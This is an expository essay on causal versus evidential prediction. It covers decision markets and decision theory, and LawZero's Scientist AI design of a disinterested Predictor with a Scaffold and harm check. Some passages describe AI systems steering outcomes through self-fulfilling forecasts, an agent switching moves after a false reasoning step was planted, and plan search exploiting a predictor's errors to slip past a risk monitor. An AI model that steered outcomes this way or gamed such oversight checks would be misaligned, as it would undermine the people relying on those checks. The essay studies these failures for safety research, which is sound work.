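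A navigation company could use this method because its drivers face the same two roads every morning. A supervisor with one weak bank sees only one outcome, which isn't enough to estimate the error. She could still pay a forecaster based on results or have two forecasters compete, because one outcome is enough to calculate the score in either case.

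## Is adopting the plan evidence or an intervention?

An honest forecaster still has to decide whether "if the town evacuates" means learning that the town has evacuated, P(Y | A), or ordering an evacuation, P(Y | do(A)). A planner that confuses the two can recommend the wrong plan even when its records are accurate.

Suppose a coastal town has records of 200 storms, 100 severe and 100 mild. Officials used the weather forecast to decide whether to evacuate, so they evacuated for 90 of the severe storms and 10 of the mild ones. The percentages in this invented example are the share of storms in which people were seriously harmed.

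| | Evacuated | Harm | Not evacuated | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 90 | 20% | 10 | 40% |
| Mild storms | 10 | 1% | 90 | 2% |
| All storms | 100 | 18.1% | 100 | 5.8% |

Evacuating halves the risk in both kinds of storm. But a planner that used only the bottom row would conclude that evacuating triples the risk and advise everyone to stay.

The two readings weight the same risks differently:

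P(harm | evacuate) = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%

P(harm | do(evacuate)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%

The first line uses the share of severe storms among the evacuations, and the second uses their share among all storms. For staying put, the same calculations give 5.8% and 21%. The town would therefore suffer half as much harm if it evacuated for every storm as it would if it never evacuated.

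The figure of 18.1% is still the right probability of harm for an insurer abroad who hears only that the town has evacuated, because the insurer should infer from the evacuation that the storm is probably severe.

The readings agree if the planner knows how severe the storm is. For a severe storm, both give 20% with evacuation and 40% without. They would also agree if the officials had always decided by tossing a coin. They differ when something the planner can't see influenced both the decision and the outcome.

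### Learning from one's own guess

A program can also misread its own actions in this way. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. A developer can train one on recordings of an expert at work and then have it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this method can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

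In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model is trained on the expert's choices and the results, but not on what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box and always gets the prize.

When the model now has to choose, it picks a box at random, say the first, and adds this choice to the record it predicts from. In every recording where somebody opened the first box, the prize was there, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half.

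The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the model's choice, then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½, because choosing a box doesn't move the prize. The model can then learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who is a little careless, pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If lever 3 were the best, the expert would be six times as likely to pull it, and a loss would be a third as likely. A model that counts both its own pull and the loss as evidence therefore doubles the odds on lever 3 relative to each of the others, raising its probability that lever 3 is the best from 20% to 33%. If it counted only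 the loss, the probability would fall to about 8%.

In two of three simulated runs of twenty pulls each, the model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong lever. In one of those two runs, it pulled the same bad lever nineteen times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more levers at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

A planner trained on the storm records could make the same error within a single plan. If it writes "evacuate" as the first step, it may plan the remaining steps for a severe storm, because 90% of the evacuations in the records were for severe storms. It might then send every ambulance to the coast because it treated its own first step as evidence of a severe storm.

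Developers can train a model to avoid this if they have an expert at hand. The model predicts the expert's action and takes its own, and then the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position. The developers grade the model on the probability it gave to the expert's answer. Recordings of the expert alone aren't enough. If the model opens the second box but the recorded expert opened the first, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened the second box can't fill the gap, because it comes from a game where the prize was somewhere else. Adding more recordings doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues called the problem open in 2021.

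### What happens in language models

A language model's own words become part of the text it predicts from. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has too little information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so the model may continue as if the name were established.

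They tested further training on the model's own attempts, a remedy that needs no expert. A small model learned from recordings of experts opening a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten of the settings were the same in every game, and the other five were random and known only to the experts. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once the experts had set the last five switches, and it predicted the same when it had guessed those settings itself. After it trained on its own successes and failures, a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

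Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake that a model can make about its own future moves. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Two thirds of the winners in its data started with a heart, so when a developer asks it to play like a winner, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and always win. It undervalues the diamond because most players in its data who started with one went on to lose. Repeated training on its own wins raises the chance that it starts with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and so on towards 1.

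A planner with this fault would avoid ambitious plans that it could finish. Much of the training that turns language models into assistants and agents uses the models' own outputs, which should reduce both faults. However, Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this reduction only in small games.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in full-sized language models. The models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals among a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a model trained to continue text will continue an error-ridden text with more errors. If so, the model is treating its past mistakes as evidence about what kind of writer it is. Models that reasoned in writing before each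 answer largely avoided the effect.

However, the model also reads its own written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested an agent choosing moves on a grid. The researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning claiming that another look at the grid had shown the agent's second choice to be correct. When the agent had given its preferred move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The sentence would have been good evidence if somebody really had checked the grid, so the agent's mistake was to accept a check that never took place. The experiment doesn't show how often agents write such sentences themselves.

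### Letting a market decide

People who bet on policies face the same ambiguity. Under *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal for governing with decision markets, voters would choose the goals, and traders' bets on the outcome of each option would determine the policies. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the prices give P(Y | A), while a government needs P(Y | do(A)).

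Suppose a company's board asks traders what the company's shares will be worth if it fires the chief executive. The traders expect the replacement to be slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin the chief executive, who owns many of the shares. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true and that the chair may go on to damage the company. The traders therefore set a low price conditional on a firing, although the firing itself would help.

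Dynomight argues that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision and the choice therefore reveals nothing about the chair. Dynomight illustrates this with a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The coin whose contracts have the higher price gets flipped. Those contracts pay $1 each if it lands heads, and the market refunds bets on the other coin.

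If traders will learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, a contract on B is almost free of risk. Either B always lands heads and the contract pays $1, or its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund, so any price below $1 is a bargain. When a user of the prediction site Manifold ran this market, the price of B rose to about 90 cents, far above the 59 cents justified by its chance of heads.

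Hanson has known of the problem since at least 2002, when slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* listed it as "decision selection bias". In his August 2025 reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that the price of B is badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. Dynomight had already acknowledged that the Manifold prices were right by the time the market closed.

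Dynomight's variant of the bet shows how much damage that order can do. Each day there is a small chance that the market closes and an equal chance that traders learn the truth about B. If the market closes first, it flips B without anyone knowing. A fair price U for B then satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U),

which gives about 74 cents. The market would choose B over A whenever it closed early, at a cost of only one percentage point. But the same equation puts B above 60 cents as long as its chance of heads is more than 3/7. A market like this could therefore pick a coin with a 43% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

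For this case, Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as a third option. No information can then arrive between the price and the choice. More generally, he would announce in advance when the decision will be made and let people with inside information trade, so that the price includes what the decision-makers know. In the storm example, the officials who had seen the weather forecast would have to bet too.

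Dynomight doubts that this is enough, because traders know different things. Each trader can learn something about what the others know from which option the market chooses, so each should bid on an option's value given that it wins. A commenter, So8res, gave what seems the best answer. A trader can safely overpay for an option that looks sure to lose, but whoever pushes an option into first place is held to the bet, and so needs to believe in it. On this view, the market still picks the best option even though the prices of losing options may be wrong. Dynomight accepts this argument for a trader who knows she is bidding last, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

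No change to the payments can make every price reflect what traders believe the policy would cause. Dynomight's proof considers two traders who agree about what will happen if the market adopts a policy but disagree about what the policy would have done in cases where the market rejects it. The market refunds their bets in those cases, so no formula can give the traders different payments. Another commenter replied that a government doesn't need accurate prices as long as the market makes the right choice. Neither side stated conditions under which the market would always do so. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site, accepts the flaw in the coin market but calls it an avoidable special case. It also reports that a market beat a human opponent 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, but the match was too short to show whether markets choose well.

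Deciding at random breaks the link between the choice and any hidden information, but it sometimes means taking a bad option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests limiting this loss by randomly rejecting only 5% of the changes that the market has approved. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, as an example based on the storm records shows. If the town cancelled 5 of its 100 evacuations at random, the average harm over all storms without an evacuation would rise only from 5.8% to about 7.2%, and evacuation would still look harmful. Among the cancelled evacuations alone, harm would average 36.2%, exactly twice the 18.1% for those that went ahead. That comparison is correct for the storms in which officials would evacuate, but it requires leaving people in the path of storms that the town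 knows to be dangerous.

Random choice is much less of a drawback when the decision is only what to check. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes bets on whether scientific findings would hold up, in which organisers might give every study the same 5% chance of being repeated. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding random choice by having experts forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences. The organisers can grade those forecasts whichever option they choose, but this works only if the proxy is a good one.

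### Good news and good effects

Philosophers have debated the same distinction for decades as a question about rational choice. Let u(o) be the value of outcome o. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

while *causal decision theory* replaces P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)). Put simply, the first recommends the act that would be the best news, and the second the act with the best effects.

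Defenders of the evidential theory have a good reply to the apparent counterexample of the storm records, where staying home is evidence of better weather but does not cause it. The officials in those records had seen a weather forecast. A mayor who has seen the same forecast already knows whatever her decision could reveal about the storm, so for her P(harm | evacuate) is 20% in a severe storm, and she evacuates. Philosophers call this reply the *tickle defence*, from the idea that a hidden cause affects a choice through some urge that the chooser can notice. It also applies to the prize and the frog. If a model took into account that it had chosen the box itself, at random, the choice would provide no evidence on either theory.

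The defence fails if the chooser can't tell what influenced her, and it doesn't remove the disagreement in *Newcomb's problem*. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box. It puts $1 million in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will leave the clear box behind. You may take just the closed box or both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. The evidential theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and its defenders ask how taking both can be rational if it reliably leaves people poorer. The causal theorist answers that the money is already in place. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives you $1,000 more, and a friend who could see inside would always tell you to take both.

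*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus. It proposes stating both theories in structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes and are standard in modern statistics. Doing so would make each example's assumptions explicit, but people could still disagree about which formula a rational person should maximise.

A planner would face something like Newcomb's problem if other people could predict its advice. Suppose depositors run a copy of the bank supervisor's planner on Thursday and withdraw their money if it recommends closing the bank on Friday. Any withdrawals have happened by Friday, so a causal forecast holds them fixed whether or not the bank closes, while an evidential forecast treats closing as a sign that they happened, which makes closing look worse. The causal theorist can still account for the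 withdrawals by treating the supervisor's earlier choice of a planner that depositors could copy as the intervention.

It also matters how much of a plan the forecast takes as given. *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a puzzle in which a door on the left leads to $7 and a door on the right leads to a black box and a white box, of which you may take one. A psychologist who knows which box you would take has put $10 in it and left the other empty. You have no idea which one you would take, so the plan "go right and take the black box" is worth $5 on average, as is the plan with the white box. The best complete plan is therefore to go left. But if you went right, you would almost certainly end up with $10. The post's solution is to allow plans that leave the later choice open, such as "go right", which a planner that ranks only complete plans would never consider.

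### Predicting your own choice

The evidential formula requires the chooser to assign probabilities to her own acts, and some philosophers think nobody can do this while deciding. On a view that goes back to Kant, prediction and decision belong to different standpoints. To decide whether to evacuate, the mayor has to regard both options as open, and if she is already certain that she will evacuate, there seems to be nothing left to decide.

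Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, agrees that predicting and deciding are distinct. You might predict that you will lose a match because you have evidence that your opponent is better, or decide to lose it for a reason such as saving your strength. Having evidence that you will do something, however strong, is not the same as deciding to do it. But she denies that being certain of a choice prevents you from making it.

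Her argument separates what is certain from what is beyond your influence. Someone with a 30% chance of developing an incurable genetic disease can't affect whether she develops it, so it would be unreasonable for her to deliberate about whether to do so. Someone who is sure that she will marry her partner still has to make that choice, because the wedding is certain only because she is certain to choose it. The future is "open" to her only in the sense that it depends on her decision.

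Hieronymi's opponents can reply that such a person is certain because she has, in effect, already decided. Hieronymi therefore considers a prediction made by somebody else. A close friend assures you that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgement, but you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as the friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence in the prediction should grow, and you don't have to forget the prediction in order to decide. This seems convincing when the predicted choice is also the one the person would want to make, as in the case Hieronymi chose.

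Certainty about its own actions creates a technical problem for a planner evaluating them, even if it creates no philosophical one. If the planner gives "stay" a probability of zero, P(harm | stay) is undefined, because computing it requires dividing by zero. The planner could then forecast anything about staying without contradicting its other probabilities. Armstrong had a similar worry about plans that nobody would ever carry out. P(harm | do(stay)) is still defined if the planner has a causal model of storms.

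An adviser is in an easier position than the person it advises, because it doesn't have to decide whether to carry out the plan. The planner that proposes water rationing can predict whether the council will enforce it, as it would predict the weather, and should advise against announcing the plan if the chance of enforcement is below 43%. The council can accept that prediction as accurate, but it can't treat its own failure to enforce the plan as outside its control.

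## Can a predictor model its own influence without having a stake in it?

A forecaster that allows for its readers' reactions may find several forecasts that would each come true if published, and choosing one of them means choosing what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes using separate programs to forecast and to choose. The paper describes part of *Scientist AI*, a design that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. A neural network called the *Predictor* estimates what would follow from each possible answer. Ordinary program code called the *Scaffold* then decides which answer people see, if any.

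### The Predictor

The Predictor takes a question y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its developers train it on a fixed set of records. It should return the *Bayesian posterior*. To calculate this, one starts with a wide range of theories about the world, gives simpler ones more weight, and reweights them all by how well they explain the records. If the records are poor, the posterior may be wrong, but the Predictor's answers cannot change it.

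Most written records come from people who wanted something, and a network that learns to continue their sentences may also learn to pursue their aims. The developers therefore label the records by source. For example, they rewrite "The tap water is safe" as "the water company stated on 3 June that the tap water is safe", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the water is safe. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements count as facts.

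The Predictor also learns to answer questions about the effects of its own answers. For the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, one such question is Q(run | do(answer = 90%)), the chance of a run if the paper announces 90%. Using do() prevents the mistake that Ortega and colleagues found in sequence models, which treated their own outputs as evidence. Announcing 90% may frighten depositors, but it doesn't show that the bank was already failing. Setting the answer therefore changes the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones.

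Events after a release have no effect on the training that produced the Predictor. The developers may record that the newspaper announced 10% and no run followed, and include this in the data for a later Predictor, but they may not adjust the current one or choose among its saved versions based on how its published forecasts turned out. This means they may not try twenty models on live users and keep the most accurate.

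The effects of answers that nobody has released are harder to learn. If the newspaper always announces 10%, no record shows what follows an announcement of 90%. The paper assumes that causes work the same way in the future as in the past, so the Predictor can learn from other panics. It also suggests adding small artificial cases in which a forecast changes its own outcome. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview that LawZero published in March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the accuracy of such estimates an open problem.

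### The Scaffold's choice

The Scaffold looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is a self-consistent forecast by the Predictor's own estimates. Suppose the Predictor has learned how the bank's depositors react. When the Scaffold tries out different answers, the Predictor returns only 10%, 60% and 90% unchanged. The Scaffold chooses among these using rules that people have written in advance and can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which here is the 10% answer.

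In earlier work at LawZero, Fornasiere and colleagues recommended that the Predictor be asked only counterfactual questions during training, of the form "what would the probability be if you answered q?", for many values of q. If several answers were self-consistent, they suggested choosing among them without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future. The July paper keeps these questions but lets the Scaffold consider the consequences openly. This seems better in the bank example, since ignoring the consequences might mean announcing 90%.

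When no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. The exact rule for choosing it matters in the example of the school with the tutoring threshold, where a forecast of 70% is wrong by ten points and a forecast just below 70%, which gets the student a tutor, is wrong by more than fifteen. A Scaffold that minimises the error would announce 70%, and the student would not get a tutor. Someone would have to write a different rule to put the student's prospects first, which the paper would also allow.

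### Training without a stake

The paper calls training *consequence-invariant* if it never favours one Predictor over another because of the effects their answers would have. Such training may still penalise a Predictor for misjudging the effects of an answer.

The paper gives a small example of the problem this is meant to prevent. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor announces the chance that the marker will move right, and the announcement makes that chance correct. If it forecasts 70%, the marker moves right 70% of the time. The same is true of any forecast between 25% and 75%, so a Predictor could steer the marker by choosing its forecast and still be perfectly accurate.

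If left and right were exchanged in every possible future, the records and the Predictor's starting probabilities would stay the same. A Predictor with no preference between the two directions should give mirror-image forecasts. If it announces a 75% chance of a move to the right when the marker is at −3, it has to announce a 75% chance of a move to the left when the marker is at 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5, because that would require pushing it right from both positions.

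The predictor could still steer the marker to zero, since pushing inward from both sides is symmetrical. The paper acknowledges this gap. The condition rules out a preference only if some rearrangement of the future would expose that preference.

The general definition covers every rearrangement σ that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. σQ is the Predictor that results from applying σ to Q's questions. Training is consequence-invariant if a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as the corresponding step from σQ to σQ′. The condition applies to the training, not the network, because random initialisation makes the network asymmetric by chance. The condition is hard to check from outside, and the paper leaves open exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

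### Comparing an answer with silence

Even an accurate, self-consistent answer can do harm, so the Scaffold compares releasing it with withholding it. The developers specify a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the probability of H both ways, and the Scaffold converts each probability p to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then calculates

log-odds of H if the answer is q − log-odds of H if there is no answer,

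and counts a negative result as zero. If the result reaches a threshold, α, the Scaffold withholds the answer. This is a no-plan forecast subtracted from a forecast that includes the answer's influence.

The water council's figures show how the check would treat the rationing plan.

| If the Scaffold releases the plan | Harm | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
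| The water company carries it out | Hospital loses pressure | 1% | 6% | 1.84 |
| The water company carries it out | Taps run dry | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| The council only announces it | Hospital loses pressure | 1% | 2% | 0.70 |
| The council only announces it | Taps run dry | 30% | 45% | 0.65 |

Log-odds give rare harms a lot of weight, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts slightly more than a rise from 30% to 45%. With a threshold of 1, the Scaffold would withhold an enforceable plan if H is loss of pressure at the hospital, but release it if H is dry taps. The check does not account for benefits.

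It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but in this town doing so leaves a 30% risk of dry taps. The paper says that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system choosing actions needs a safe default.

Many small increases can add up to a large one. Twenty releases that each add 0.09 to the log-odds could together raise the hospital's risk from 1% to almost 6%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use, but doesn't show how to choose α so that the Scaffold stays within it.

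*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with an agent that is allowed to take any action with at most a 10% risk of disaster. If it takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 93%.

Their own check uses the highest risk given by any theory that still fits the evidence reasonably well. This is more cautious than using the posterior, which averages over theories. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The true risk can't be higher than the most worried member's estimate. When theories differ in credibility, they can prove only that this bound holds with high probability, and only if the true theory was among those considered.

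Both approaches were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if it pays out too much. Averaging the theories prevented every explosion when the threshold was strict, but explosions were frequent when it was looser. Using the most worrying theory kept explosions rare even with a loose threshold if the check counted enough theories as credible, but it then blocked nearly every pull, so the agent earned very little.

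### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The harm check relies on the Predictor, which could defeat it by underestimating harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does this consistently enough to cause a disaster. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, would raise the log-odds of H beyond the limit for the whole period. The main theorem is

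P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined using groups of randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

The case for a small R is that a disaster requires many mistakes in the same direction. The paper's example is a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training does not reward a Predictor for the harm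 it would cause, so only an accidental correlation could favour dangerous Predictors.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the figure only as an illustration. But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. If a Predictor wrongly classed flattering a lonely person as harmless, that one error could lead it to approve thousands of harmful replies. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous but argues that it should be rare, partly because it would conflict with much of the other evidence. That is plausible for errors that show up in training, but nobody has measured how often other errors occur.

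In practice, no one can calculate C or R directly either. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. This would refute the claim that R is small if they found many, but it would not prove the claim even if they found none.

Another assumption is that the exact posterior would be safe to use with the harm check. If the records don't reveal a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it. A simpler result in the appendix, which needs no assumption about C, is that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and the system becomes as safe as the posterior. This result doesn't establish how safe the system is before training brings the Predictor close enough to the posterior.

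The title of LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), suggests more than the theorem proves. The paper doesn't cover people who misuse honest predictions, questions designed to mislead the system, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also doesn't cover several Predictors that influence one another, which was a problem for counterfactual oracles too. It only partly addresses the possibility that a network contains information that its answers don't express.

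There is also no complete system to test. The paper lists requirements for labelling the records but gives no finished method. Calculating the exact posterior is generally impossible, so developers would have to approximate it. The paper reports no experiments. It also says that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although experiments with a Predictor built that way could still provide useful evidence.

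### Is choosing an answer already an act?

Heitzig agrees that the Predictor should model its own influence. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so he sees no reason to remove the effect. He worries about the choice among self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to get outcomes it prefers.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. She and her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how hard they work and how much money they put in. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 40%. A counterfactual oracle would answer 40%, but reading "40%" lowers the chance to 31%, so the answer is wrong once they read it. The objection applies to oracles that learn from erased answers, but not to the question that Fornasiere and colleagues recommended, which is already conditional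 on the founder reading q.

Heitzig gives a formula for how people react, including how they react to a range of values. It produces these figures:

| What the oracle announces | Chance of success that results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 23% |
| "Either 31% or 40%" | 27% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| "Between 10% and 90%" | 41% |

The self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%, although 80% is unstable, like 60% in the bank example. An oracle that picks any of the three decides something important about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for choosing among them.

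Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to announce a set of probabilities. If the only requirement were that the true chance fall within the set, a set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% would both pass, so the oracle would again have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% would always pass but would be uninformative.

He therefore allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. He requires

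C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ is any part of C that a reader might settle on, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. Whichever part the founder believes, the resulting chance has to be in the set, and every value in the set has to result from believing some part of it. A mathematical theorem guarantees that there is always a smallest such set, and the oracle reports that one.

A program can build the set from silence, without the oracle making any choices. Silence leads to 40%, so the program adds 40%. Believing 40% leads to 31%, so it adds 31% too. The possible beliefs now include 31% alone and "either 31% or 40%", which add 23% and 27% to the set. Repeating this gives roughly every value from 10% to 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%.

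The answer is awkward to read, though, and it leaves out the optimistic outcomes, 80% and 90%, because the calculation starts from silence and moves down towards 10%. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every self-consistent answer, which gives "between 10% and 90%". This represents the optimistic outcomes better but gives the founder very little information. He leaves open which version is better, so somebody still has to choose, although they can do so once and in public.

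A rule that involves no choice can also do harm. In Heitzig's formula, the founder reacts to the lowest and highest values in the set. For the smallest set these are 10% and 40%, and announcing it lowers her chance of success to about 22%, from the 40% she would have had if the oracle had said nothing. Heitzig's rule prevents the oracle from favouring an outcome, but the rule would still need something like LawZero's harm check to detect that the answer hurts her.

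The calculation can also become very large, because a set with n values has 2ⁿ subsets. After five rounds there could be 65,536 values to consider. To reduce the work, Heitzig allows only unbroken ranges, or shapes from a fixed finite list when the answer has several dimensions. For the company whose profit is 6 without a forecast and 10.5 with a self-consistent one, the answer would be "between 6 and 10.5", provided investors treat a range like its midpoint.

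Heitzig presents his rule as a way for LawZero's Scaffold to choose without discretion, but notes that the Scaffold releases a single answer, while his oracle releases a set of answers. He also suggests using sets in the harm check. The Scaffold would release the answer if the whole range of estimated risk is low, and could refer the case to a person if only part of the range is low.

### Does following its plans bring the agent back?

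A critic can object that the predictor's lack of a stake doesn't matter once people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, describes how a user could turn the predictor into an agent. The user asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, has a program take that action, reports the result and asks again. For example, a town's water company might ask what a ruthless manager would do to keep the taps running, and the Predictor might correctly answer that he would cut off the hospital. The Predictor has no goal of harming anyone, but a company that follows its answers will behave like the ruthless manager.

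Fornasiere and colleagues would bar the public from asking how agents behave and have another copy of the system screen out harmful questions. These measures would block the water company's question, but a planner doesn't need to ask it. The Scaffold could go through a thousand rationing plans, ask for the risk of dry taps under each, and recommend the plan with the lowest risk, much as Karnofsky's tool would.

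One reply is that an honest Predictor would still answer differently from an agent. Suppose the council secretly decides to do the opposite of whatever the system recommends. An agent that wanted rationing and knew of this decision would recommend against rationing. An honest Predictor wouldn't change the risk it gives for each plan, because its answer doesn't depend on which plan the council intends to choose. This reply is convincing for questions about the effects of a given plan, but weaker when the answer itself changes the outcome. In that case the answer depends on how readers will react, and the Scaffold may have several answers to choose from.

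*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. It argues that the goals are then in the Scaffold's code, where people can read and change them, instead of hidden in the network. This helps the water council, which could see that the program scores plans only by dry taps and add the hospital to the scoring.

But readable goals don't prevent a search from exploiting the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the hospital's risk for five plans in a thousand. Someone asking about one plan will probably not encounter the error, but a program that looks for the plan with the lowest estimated risks is much more likely to find one of the five, just as the Diplomacy agents picked the orders that their world model overrated most. Bengio and colleagues listed a version of this among their open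 problems in 2024, noting that an agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the program that estimates their risk.

This also weakens the argument that disasters are unlikely because they require many mistakes in the same direction. Scattered mistakes are mostly harmless while people ask unrelated questions, but a search for plans can select for the mistakes that make a dangerous plan look safe. The theorem doesn't cover systems that use the Predictor this way, and the paper leaves the safety case for them to future work.
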